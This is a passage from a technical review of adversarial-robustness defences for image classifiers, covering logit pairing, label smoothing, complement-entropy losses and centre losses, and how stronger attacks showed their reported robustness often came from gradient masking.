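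These figures come from targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues chose them because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the predicted label from one dog breed to a similar one. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and no attack took more than ten steps.

### More steps, larger steps, more starts

A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released test code was enough to reduce the network's accuracy sharply. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network give the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of pictures. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

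Engstrom and colleagues thought the training objective was partly to blame. Unlike Mądry's version of adversarial training, Kannan's also minimises the loss on clean images, and it trains on attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, which are easier to resist.

Engstrom's result does not directly refute the 27.9%, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's team that the published figures came from other networks, which had not been released. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also object that the network Engstrom tested had learned its labels only from clean pictures, whereas Kannan's paper mainly recommended pairing on top of adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues ran the broadest retest. They trained their own networks with each loss, searched over many combinations of step size and step count, and repeated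 the attack from many random starting points. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pictures.

| Network | Clean | PGD, default settings | Larger and more steps | The same, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
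| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are low throughout because the perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the usual one. Squeezing scored 11 points higher than adversarial training under the default attack but 5 points lower under the strongest attack. It reduced clean accuracy only slightly, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but added almost no robustness.

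### Jagged loss surfaces

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test pictures and found many separate peaks where an ordinary network has a smooth slope. PGD climbs in small steps from its starting point, so it can get stuck on a low peak where every small step lowers the loss and the picture is still classified correctly. There may be a higher peak within the limit where the picture is misclassified.

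A larger step can carry the attack over the dip between two hills. On MNIST the best step was 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, when the default is 2.55. Restarts help in another way, since each new starting point may lie on a different slope. Suppose one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial example. A single run then misses it 99.9% of the time and a hundred runs still miss it 90% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is about 0.005%. For some MNIST pictures the odds were about that poor. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single pictures, and in some cases only a few reached a loss of 2.3. (Above that value the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so with ten classes another one must be ahead.)

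Shafahi's nine starting points were therefore far too few. Their other evidence was that the loss looked smooth in plots around eight pictures. But each plot shows only two of 3,072 directions, and it can make a network look more or less robust than it is. Mosbach's MNIST network, trained with adversarial pairing but no other adversarial training, had a loss peak right at the original picture. This would usually suggest masking, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy under 10,000 restarts.

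With 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each, PGD can need up to two million gradient computations for one picture. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the random search later built into AutoAttack, got similar results from a single run of at most 20,000 tries. It cut the accuracy of networks trained with logit squeezing to 2.6% on MNIST, lower than PGD had managed, and to 7.2% on CIFAR-10. With clean logit pairing, accuracy fell to 6.1% on MNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10. Random search doesn't follow slopes, so small hills hinder it less. An attack that estimates the slope by scoring many randomly altered copies of the picture got stuck much as PGD did, and left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

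### What adversarial logit pairing kept

Adversarial logit pairing did better in Mosbach's tests than the losses that take little compute. The next table compares how networks trained with and without the pairing term performed under the strongest attack. "Half" means that half of the training pictures were adversarial, and "all" means that all of them were.

| Adversarial training | Robust, without pairing | Robust, with pairing | Clean, without → with |
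|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half | 88.2% | 89.9% | 99.1% → 98.3% |
| MNIST, all | 88.0% | 85.7% | 98.9% → 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, half | 7.3% | 10.5% | 73.8% → 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all | 6.7% | 6.4% | 65.7% → 65.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half | 9.4% | 13.5% | 46.3% → 45.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all | 16.3% | 16.5% | 41.2% → 37.0% |

Pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 points when half the pictures were clean. When all of them were adversarial, it added nothing or did harm. The 0.2-point difference on Tiny ImageNet is only two pictures. Perhaps pairing makes up for some of the adversarial training lost when half the pictures are clean. On CIFAR-10 it did more than that, since pairing with no other adversarial training reached 10.7%, the best result. The same method reached only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet.

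Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure that even these gains were real, because pairing can distort the loss surface and a stronger attack might remove them. Even if real, they are far smaller than the rise from 3.9% to 27.9%. The accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under a stronger one.

### Label smoothing without adversarial training

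Label smoothing was an older defence. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow suggested it in 2016 as a substitute for defensive distillation that needs less computation, and several later groups reported good results with it. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, generalised the method by letting the share α go to other classes, such as the least likely one. They found that smoothing beat ordinary training against four attacks and often matched adversarial training. But they admit in a footnote that on two of their set-ups they ran one of the attacks for too few steps, and that more steps would have broken the networks.

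Fu and colleagues showed how much 20-step PGD can overstate robustness. With α = 0.9 and no noise, their CIFAR-10 network classified 94.74% of clean pictures correctly and 74.83% under this attack, compared with 51.24% for an adversarially trained network under the same attack. PGD with ten larger steps lowered accuracy more than PGD with twenty smaller ones, which already suggested that the 74.83% was misleading. AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy, which begins with large steps, cut accuracy to 6.86%. An attack that chooses its starting points to spread out the network's outputs cut it to 0.15%. The adversarially trained network kept about 49% accuracy under both.

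It is less clear why the gradients mislead attacks. Rounding can't be the cause when the logits span less than one unit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one possible mechanism. An attack on the logit gap tries both to lower the correct logit and to raise a rival. If the first gradient is much steeper, the attack follows it to an input where the correct logit has dropped but is still the largest. Fu and colleagues considered this explanation too sweeping for label smoothing, but said they had not found the cause themselves.

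They still thought label smoothing was worth using where a modest defence must add little computation, since it adds none and defeats the most common attacks. Their last experiment is evidence against this. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the other two. The smoothed network got 8.15% right, and the adversarially trained network got 85.15%. An attacker who has never seen the smoothed network can therefore beat it by running standard PGD on an ordinary network.

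### Label smoothing inside adversarial training

Label smoothing during adversarial training has held up better, though its effect is small. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained two CIFAR-10 architectures on PGD examples and varied only α.

| α | Smaller network: clean | Smaller network: AutoAttack | Larger network: clean | Larger network: AutoAttack |
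|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 48.76% | 85.96% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 82.73% | 49.20% | 86.09% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 49.24% | 85.99% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 82.39% | 48.83% | 86.19% | 52.71% |

The best settings add 0.7 to 0.8 points without changing clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing corrects overconfidence, because an adversarially trained network classifies only 80 to 85% of clean pictures correctly, so a target of 100% certainty is too high. They also warn that smoothing may mask gradients, even here. But smoothing also improved accuracy against a separate attack that uses no gradients, by up to 0.4 points on the smaller network and 0.9 on the larger, so masking probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Changing the weight decay, a routine setting that keeps the weights small, had a much larger effect, raising the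 larger network's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%.

Recent work mostly replaces the uniform share α with something more informative. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a common form in which a second, already trained network provides the soft labels:

L = (1 − λ) CE(z(x′), y) + λ KL(z(x′)/T, z_teacher(x′)/T)

The KL term compares the probabilities that the two sets of logits produce. Researchers use such losses against robust overfitting, in which accuracy on new pictures under attack starts to fall as training continues. These losses improve results, but according to the paper there is still no agreed explanation.

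*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) varies the smoothing by class. With α = 0.2 for every class, the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes had robust accuracies of 24.2% and 30.9%. Lowering α to 0.05 for hard classes and raising it to 0.35 for easy ones improved both, and the average rose slightly. That comparison used PGD, the attack that label smoothing misleads most, so Pang's table is still better evidence of what smoothing adds. Too much smoothing can also do harm outside image recognition. In *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detectors trained on ordinary examples, blending 10 or 20% of another model's predictions into the labels made the detector harder to evade, but blending in a large share made it easier.

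## Guided complement entropy and other losses that act on the wrong classes

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small target, mainly to keep the network from becoming overconfident. A group of losses that began to appear in 2019 concentrates on the wrong classes. Cross-entropy is the same whether the network scores a cat picture as 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% frog or as 60% cat, 20% dog and 20% frog, but in the first case dog is an obvious target for an attacker. The hope was that evening out the wrong classes' probabilities during training would leave none of them close enough to the correct class for a small change to the picture to put it ahead.

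Evening out the wrong classes' probabilities helps by increasing the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. With the cat fixed at 60%, that lead grows from 0.69 logits in the first case to 1.10 in the second. But by Shafahi's formula for the smallest successful change, robustness also depends on how fast the lead closes when the pixels change, and a loss computed on clean pictures doesn't control that. Dogs still look more like cats than frogs do, even if the network has learned to give dog and frog the same score.

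### Complement entropy

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Complement Objective Training*, measured evenness with a quantity they called complement entropy. It leaves out the correct class and rescales the other probabilities so that they sum to one:

q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

H = −Σ q_j log q_j  (sum over the wrong classes)

H is zero when one wrong class has all the remaining probability, and it reaches its maximum, log(K − 1), when all the wrong classes have equal probability. For the cat picture with 30% dog and 10% frog, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and H is 0.562. If dog and frog have 20% each, H is 0.693, the maximum for two wrong classes.

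Complement objective training updates the weights twice for each batch, first to lower cross-entropy and then to raise H. The second update needs its own forward and backward pass, and training took about 1.6 times as long in practice. Clean error fell a little in all the image experiments. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, it fell from 7.56% to an average of 6.99% over five runs.

The evidence for robustness was weak. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, the same network's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 47.3%. The attack on the new network followed the sum of the gradients of both objectives, and Chen and colleagues suggested that the complement gradient might misdirect the perturbation. That would be a fault in the attack, which their other results also suggest. For all five architectures they trained with the method, adversarial examples built on an ordinary network did more damage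 than examples built on the defended network itself, even though an attacker with full access should do better than one without it.

### Adding the guiding factor

Much the same team then suspected that the two objectives were competing. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, merged them into one loss, which needs only one update per batch:

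L = p_y^α · [Σ q_j log q_j] / log(K − 1)  (sum over the wrong classes)

The part after the dot is the negative of complement entropy, divided by the maximum complement entropy so that it ranges from 0 to −1. The part before the dot, p_y^α, is the guiding factor, and the developer chooses the exponent α. The best possible loss is −1, which the network approaches as it gives the correct class a probability near 1 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes.

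(The printed equation has another minus sign in front. With it, the loss would run from 0 to +1, and minimising it would drive the correct class's probability down. This conflicts with the range of 0 to −1 that Chen and colleagues state for the normalised entropy factor, and with their plots, in which the loss falls towards the correct answer. The sign is evidently a slip.)

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α = 1/3, the guiding factor is 0.843 and the scaled entropy is 0.562/0.693 = 0.811, so the loss is −0.68. The table compares this with three other predictions.

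| Probabilities (correct, wrong, wrong) | Cross-entropy | Guided loss, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.511 | −0.68 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.511 | −0.84 |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.105 | −0.45 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.105 | −0.97 |

The guided loss depends heavily on how evenly probability is spread across the wrong classes. The third prediction gives the right answer a much higher probability than the first does, yet its guided loss is worse because one wrong class is nine times as likely as the other.

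Without the guiding factor, a network that gave all three classes a third each would score as well as a perfect one. The factor removes that loophole, and it also delays the flattening until the network has some idea of the answer. A little algebra shows how the two parts combine:

−log(−L) = α · CE − log[H / log(K − 1)]

For a single picture, then, lowering the guided loss means lowering a weighted cross-entropy plus a penalty for uneven wrong classes, and a smaller α puts more weight on the penalty. Across many pictures, the guided loss differs from that sum because its gradient shrinks along with the guiding factor, so a picture that the network gets badly wrong has little influence on training. If p_y is 0.001, the factor is 0.10 with α = 1/3 and 0.03 with α = 1/2.

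This may be why the exponent affects clean error so much, as Chen and colleagues found.

| Clean error | Cross-entropy | α = 1/2 | α = 1/3 | α = 1/4 | α = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80% | 0.61% | 0.67% | 0.64% | 0.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.99% | 9.18% | 7.18% | 6.93% | 6.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.90% | 40.59% | 31.75% | 31.80% | 31.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.54% | 43.36% | 38.56% | 38.69% | 38.26% |

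With α = 1/2, error on CIFAR-100 rose by almost nine percentage points. Early in training, a network with 100 classes gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01, so the guiding factor is small for nearly every image. On handwritten digits, which have only ten classes, the same exponent gave the best result.

### "Adversarial defense for free"

Chen and colleagues advertised the method as "adversarial defense for free". It needs no adversarial examples or second network, and it lowered clean error on all four datasets with α = 1/3, the value they used in all their robustness tests. They tested it against six attacks. Three were the one-step method, the C&W attack and PGD with 40 steps. The fourth, JSMA, changes a few pixels by a large amount. The basic iterative method (BIM), run for ten steps, resembles PGD but starts from the unaltered picture. The momentum iterative method (MIM),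 run for 40 steps, also starts from the unaltered picture and carries over part of the previous direction at each step.

The table gives the guided networks' accuracy under the four attacks that have a perturbation limit similar to the usual one. A limit of 0.04 is about 10/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.04 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.12 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 41.22% | 14.82% | 11.81% | 47.21% |
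| BIM | 19.59% | 3.03% | 1.97% | 33.45% |
| MIM | 15.44% | 13.10% | 12.69% | 38.78% |
| PGD | 5.91% | 1.89% | 1.66% | 2.22% |

The lowest figure in each column is the relevant measure of robustness, and on CIFAR-10 at the smallest limit it is 5.91%. Every entry looks like an improvement over ordinary networks, which scored at most 0.25% under the three iterative attacks at these limits. Mądry's adversarially trained network, however, kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 8/255.

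Even the low accuracies may overstate how robust the networks are. Under MIM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than three points when the limit on the attacker's changes grew fivefold. At ε = 0.2 the attacker may move each colour value by 51 out of 255, so an attack that still fails there has probably got stuck. On MNIST, BIM and MIM left more than a third of the pictures correctly classified, while PGD left 2.22%. The number of steps can't explain the gap between MIM and PGD, because both took 40, but PGD starts from a random point instead of the original picture. Most likely, the gradient exactly at the original is useless for many pictures, and the random start gets PGD away from it.

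The C&W results have the same problem. This version of the attack can change a picture by any amount, so an adversarial version of every picture is within its reach. Yet the attack failed on 25.6% of the MNIST pictures, so its search must have missed the adversarial versions that exist. On CIFAR-10 it failed on only 0.8%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found a similar symptom of gradient masking in another published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, which kept some accuracy even under PGD with no limit on the size of the change.

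There is also some doubt about what the attacks maximised. Chen and colleagues define the one-step method as raising the network's training loss, which for these networks would be the guided loss. An attacker can raise that loss without changing the decision. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for the correct class and 0.399 and 0.001 for the wrong classes give a loss of −0.02, which is almost the highest possible because the wrong classes are so uneven. Attacks that followed the definition would therefore have worked partly towards making the wrong classes uneven, which need not cause an error.

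Finally, Chen and colleagues tried the guided loss in adversarial training, generating the adversarial examples with cross-entropy and using the guided loss only to update the weights. Accuracy under PGD rose from 41.50% to 41.57% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04, from 12.93% to 13.16% at ε = 0.08, and from 83.67% to 83.85% on MNIST. The largest gain was 23 images in a test set of 10,000, which is smaller than the difference one would expect from chance alone. Flattening the probabilities of the wrong classes therefore seems to add nothing to adversarial training.

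### The probabilistically compact loss

Flattening treats all the wrong classes alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous ones. They raised the perturbation limit in small steps and recorded where each newly fooled picture ended up. On CIFAR-10, most landed in the class that had been the runner-up on the clean picture. Training, they reasoned, should therefore widen the gap between the correct class and its likeliest rivals. Their loss, unlike those that fix where each class should lie in the network's internal feature space, works on the probabilities:

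L = Σ max(0, p_j + ξ − p_y)  (sum over the wrong classes)

A wrong class stops contributing once it trails the correct one by the margin ξ, which they set at 0.995.

With so large a margin, the loss hardly does what they intended. A rival can't trail by 0.995 unless p_y is at least 0.995. Below that, every wrong class contributes, and the sum simplifies to

L = (1 − p_y) + (K − 1)(ξ − p_y)

Like cross-entropy, this loss depends only on p_y and not on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes, except when p_y is between 0.995 and 0.9975. Above that range, the loss is zero. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two terms are 0.695 and 0.495, which add up to 1.19. For 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, both terms are 0.595, which again add up to 1.19. For most pictures, the gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy and differs only in size, with less weight on the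 pictures that the network gets badly wrong. That may be why Li and colleagues used plain cross-entropy for the first half of training.

Any real difference must come mostly from a second term, the logit constraint, which adds

λ · max(0, z_y − z_j)

where j is the likeliest wrong class and λ is 0.05. This penalises the correct class's lead in logits, so it is a close relative of logit squeezing. Li and colleagues justify it with a bound. The gradient of the lead, they argue, can't be larger than the lead itself divided by the size of the perturbation, so a smaller lead means a gentler slope. The bound assumes that the lead stays positive under attack, however, and this is just what the defence is meant to achieve. If an attack turns a lead of 5 into a deficit of 5, the lead has changed by 10, and the bound fails.

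On CIFAR-10, a 13-layer network trained this way had 91.2% clean accuracy, compared with 91.6% for cross-entropy. The last column of the table shows its accuracy on adversarial examples generated using a different network.

| Limit | One step | PGD, 40 steps | MIM, 40 steps | MIM, built on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 53.1% | 27.6% | 34.3% | 42.0% |
| 0.12 | 30.3% | 14.6% | 32.7% | 16.3% |
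| 0.2 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 32.4% | 11.2% |

On the architecture that Chen and colleagues used, Li's network had 10.2% accuracy under PGD at the smallest perturbation limit, compared with 5.9% for guided complement entropy. Under BIM at the same limit, however, Li's network had 16.6% accuracy, compared with 19.6% for Chen's.

Li and colleagues said that their method did not rely on gradient masking because iterative attacks were stronger than the one-step attack, attackers with full access did better than those without it, and accuracy fell as the limit grew, until nearly every attack succeeded. Their tables contain exceptions to all three. At a limit of 0.2, a single step reduced accuracy more than 40 steps of MIM, and on photographs of house numbers it reduced accuracy more than all three iterative attacks. At both of the larger limits, MIM worked better when the attacker built the examples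 on another network. Accuracy under MIM barely changed between limits of 0.04 and 0.2.

The clearest exception is on CIFAR-100 at a limit of 0.015, about 4/255. PGD left 52.6% accuracy there, while SPSA, which estimates the slope from the scores of randomly altered copies of the image instead of computing gradients, left 22.1%. Against the cross-entropy network, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, leaving 0.4% accuracy to SPSA's 3.9%. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) examined leading defences that generally passed such checks and concluded that they might still be masking gradients, so passing would not have ruled out masking here.

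Li and colleagues reported a larger gain from combining their loss with adversarial training than Chen's team had. PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04 rose from 11.4% to 33.7%. But 11.4% is low for adversarial training. Chen's adversarially trained network, which used plain cross-entropy and a different architecture, reached 41.50% at the same ε.

### An all-one target for surgical images

The idea of acting on the wrong classes returned in Ding and Möller (2025), *Effects of Composite Cross-Entropy Loss on Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks to recognise seven surgical tools in frames from videos of gallbladder operations, and added a second cross-entropy term whose target is 1 for every class:

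L = w₁ · (−log p_y) + w₂ · (−Σ log p_i)  (sum over all classes)

Since the probabilities must sum to one, no prediction can meet this target, and the second term is lowest when all seven classes have equal probability. Ding and Möller compare this term to pushing each picture towards a random wrong class, as an attacker might, while the first term keeps the correct class ahead.

The formula is equivalent to label smoothing. With w₁ = 5/6 and w₂ = 1/6, the correct class has a weight of 1 and each of the six wrong classes has a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2, gives targets of 0.5 for the correct class and 0.083 for each wrong class, the same as label smoothing with α = 0.58. Ding and Möller mention label smoothing as related work but say that nobody had evaluated its effect on adversarial attacks, although Fu, Shafahi and others had done so years earlier.

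They tested only against PGD, with a perturbation limit of 2, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, which would be a quarter of the usual limit. Accuracy under attack was 2.57% with plain cross-entropy. With the composite loss at w₁ = 5/6, it was 9.74% in one run and 31.09% in another, and the paper's headline figure of 31% comes from the better run. With w₁ = 1, two runs gave 17.73% and 20.03%. On a second architecture, EfficientNet, accuracy under attack rose only from 0% to 4.94%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.74% to 88.83%. The composite losses also generally took longer to train.

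Ding and Möller also measured how the logits of different pictures were arranged. In the run that scored 31.09%, the average distance between class centres was 0.66, compared with 11.84 for cross-entropy, and the average distance from a picture to its own class's centre was 0.29, compared with 4.62. Both distances were 16 to 18 times smaller. The classes were no further apart relative to their spread than with cross-entropy, so the loss had mainly made the logits smaller.

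Adversarial training on the same images gave 80.47% accuracy under the same attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.66%, slightly above the 91.53% for plain cross-entropy. Adversarial training therefore didn't reduce clean accuracy in this setting, so a defence that needs less computation had no such loss to avoid.

### Independent tests

As of late 2026, no AutoAttack results seem to have been published for guided complement entropy, the probabilistically compact loss or the all-one target. Results for other networks suggest what to expect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench keep about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

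Guided complement entropy has had one outside test, in which language models wrote the attacks. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the models the code of 51 published defences. Five of the six set-ups produced no working attack on the network trained with guided complement entropy. The sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, cut that network's accuracy from 99.6% to 0.6%. The accuracy before the attack suggests that this was the handwritten-digit network, for which the benchmark limits perturbations to 0.3.

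Carlini and colleagues warn against taking any single result as a definitive break, because they may have used simplified versions of some defences or poor settings. But their result here is close to Chen's own, from a PGD attack that left only 2.22% accuracy at the same limit.

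## Max-Mahalanobis centre loss and other fixed targets

The losses described so far work on the logits or on the probabilities the softmax makes from them. Another group assigns each class a fixed point in space and trains the network to place every picture near the point for its class. At test time, the network predicts the class whose point is nearest. Cross-entropy rewards the network for inflating its logits, because the loss keeps falling as they grow. Fixed points remove this incentive, since overshooting a point raises the loss. The designers also hoped that tight, widely separated clusters would make the network robust, because a small change to a picture should not move it from one cluster to another.

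### Random codewords

In an early version, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) gave each class a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed during training. The network produced 128 outputs in the same range, and training minimised the squared error between these outputs and the correct class's codeword. This method replaces the softmax output layer, so it is not strictly a loss-only defence. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0%, compared with 93.3% for cross-entropy.

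Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the attack's settings. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the usual limit, accuracy was 83.9% after 40 small steps of PGD but 39.0% after 10 larger steps of BIM. The two attacks are very similar, so a gap this large suggests misleading gradients.

The standard C&W attack assumes that the largest output marks the predicted class, which is false for a codeword network, and it reached its chosen wrong class on only 36.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Saito and Roy rewrote it to compare distances to the codewords, which raised its success rate to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on handwritten digits. Both versions always succeeded against networks trained with cross-entropy, and Saito and Roy counted the remaining difference as robustness. But the attack had no perturbation limit, so its failures show only that the search didn't find a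 perturbation that worked, as with guided complement entropy.

They also trained a network with squared error but an ordinary softmax and ordinary targets. Its accuracy under an untargeted C&W attack was 4.4%, against 2.2% for cross-entropy, even though the bound on the sensitivity of some layers was up to three times lower than with cross-entropy.

### The case for dense features

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) supplied a theory for fixed targets in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. The theory concerns a network's features, the numbers in the next-to-last layer from which the last layer computes the logits. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that learning a robust classifier can take many more training examples than learning an ordinary one. New labelled pictures are expensive, so Pang and colleagues proposed packing the features of the existing pictures closely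 together, so that each picture would have many neighbours from its own class. They expected these neighbours to provide enough data locally for robust learning.

They argued that cross-entropy works against this. It depends only on the differences between logits, so training can keep lowering it by moving features further out, where they spread thinly. (Features don't really run off to infinity, partly because most networks rescale their internal signals.) The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss drops the softmax during training and uses the squared distance to a preset centre:

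L = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

Here z is the picture's feature vector and μ_y is the centre for its class. The loss is named after a mixture of bell-shaped clusters around these centres. Pang and colleagues compute the centres before training and never move them. If the centres could move, the network could reduce this loss to zero by moving every feature vector and every centre to the same point.

All the centres have the same length, here 10, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle with sides of 17.3. For example, cat could be at (10, 0), dog at (−5, 8.66) and frog at (−5, −8.66). Four classes give a regular tetrahedron. In general, the cosine of the angle between any two of K centres is −1/(K − 1), so for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 the angle is about 96 degrees and the distance 14.9.

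### What the density theorem leaves out

Pang and colleagues define density as the number of training pictures whose features fall in a small region, divided by the region's volume. For the centre loss, they prove that the density near a feature with loss C is proportional to

N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

where N_k is the number of training pictures in the class, p_k(C) describes how common that loss value is within the class, and d is the number of feature dimensions. Surfaces of equal loss are spheres around the centre, and the theorem treats the features on each sphere as evenly spread. As the loss falls, the spheres shrink and the same pictures occupy far less volume. (The exponent should be (d−2)/2, because the proof uses the change in loss as the thickness of a shell instead of the change in radius. The conclusion is the same.)

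A companion theorem covers losses that use a softmax. The relevant count is then the number of pictures that share both a label and a most likely wrong class, which averages N/K² for N pictures and K classes, instead of N/K. For ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and 1,000 classes, that is about 1.3 pictures instead of 1,300. This theorem needs more assumptions, because it replaces the sum over wrong classes with its largest term and requires the two classes being compared to have clusters of different widths. Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to equal widths, so the theorem does not cover it. Pang and colleagues say only that cross-entropy does not explicitly control density.

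Even if both theorems held without exception, they would describe only where the network places the training pictures in feature space. Robustness depends on where it places altered pictures, and density is a poor guide to that. In a space of 64 dimensions, shrinking every feature and every centre tenfold raises the density by a factor of 10⁶⁴, but each picture still has the same nearest centre, so the adversarial examples do not change.

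The missing step is a limit on how far the features can move when the pixels change. Suppose the features of a CIFAR-10 picture sit exactly on their class centre. The nearest boundary with another class is about 7.5 away, half the distance of 14.9 between centres, so the picture is safe if no permitted change to its pixels moves its features further than that. An inequality cited by Saito and Roy likewise limits the expected loss under attack to at most the clean loss plus a term that grows with the perturbation limit and with the network's sensitivity to its input. The centre loss lowers the clean loss but has no term for the sensitivity.

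### The original results

The loss adds little computation because a squared distance takes no extra pass through the network, and Pang and colleagues found that training converged faster than with cross-entropy. Clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 and fell from 72.9% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under 50 steps of untargeted PGD. The adversarially trained networks were trained against either targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, or untargeted attacks, which aim for any error.

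| Training | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| Centre loss | 92.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Centre loss, 110-layer network | 93.6% | 31.4% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial, targeted, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial, targeted, centre loss | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial, untargeted, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
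| Adversarial, untargeted, centre loss | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

In one pair of rows, the network that combined targeted adversarial training with the centre loss lost only 8 points when the perturbation limit doubled, while its cross-entropy counterpart lost 32. This gap should have raised doubts. Either the centre loss had made the network far more robust to perturbations twice as large as those in its training, or the attack had stalled.

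Pang and colleagues checked for masked gradients by running SPSA with larger and larger batches of the altered copies from which it estimates slopes. Accuracy fell from 57.0% with 128 copies to 37.0% with 8,192, close to the 36.0% under PGD with the same number of steps. They took this agreement as a sign of genuine robustness, but it shows only that SPSA estimated the slope of the attack's loss well. If that loss leads in an unhelpful direction, an attack that follows it will fail whether the slope is exact or estimated.

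The gains against random changes are easier to believe because measuring them doesn't depend on finding a strong attack. The centre loss raised accuracy from 52.0% to 69.3% on test pictures with Gaussian noise, and from 83.5% to 87.2% on randomly rotated ones. But random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, and adversarial training handled the noise better, with accuracy of at least 78.9%.

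### Aiming at the centres

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence to represent those that replace cross-entropy. They first looked at its logits, which are the negated squared distances to the centres. The largest logit tended to be near 0 and all the others near −200. Those values fit the geometry, because a feature on its own centre is at a squared distance of 0 from it and 222 from each of the other nine. A gap of 200 makes the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as happened with networks trained at a high temperature.

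Dividing the logits by a large constant had fixed the attack on defensive distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Part of the reason may be that the rescaled cross-entropy pulls the features towards all nine wrong centres at once. When those pulls are equal, they add up to a push from the correct centre towards the origin, where all ten centres are equally far away. The features have to move 10 units in that direction before the decision can change, compared with 7.5 towards a single wrong centre.

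Tramèr and colleagues therefore went back to the rule that the network uses to classify, which is to pick the nearest centre. For each wrong class i they minimised

‖z − μ_i‖²

directly, and they counted the attack as successful if it worked for any of the nine. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

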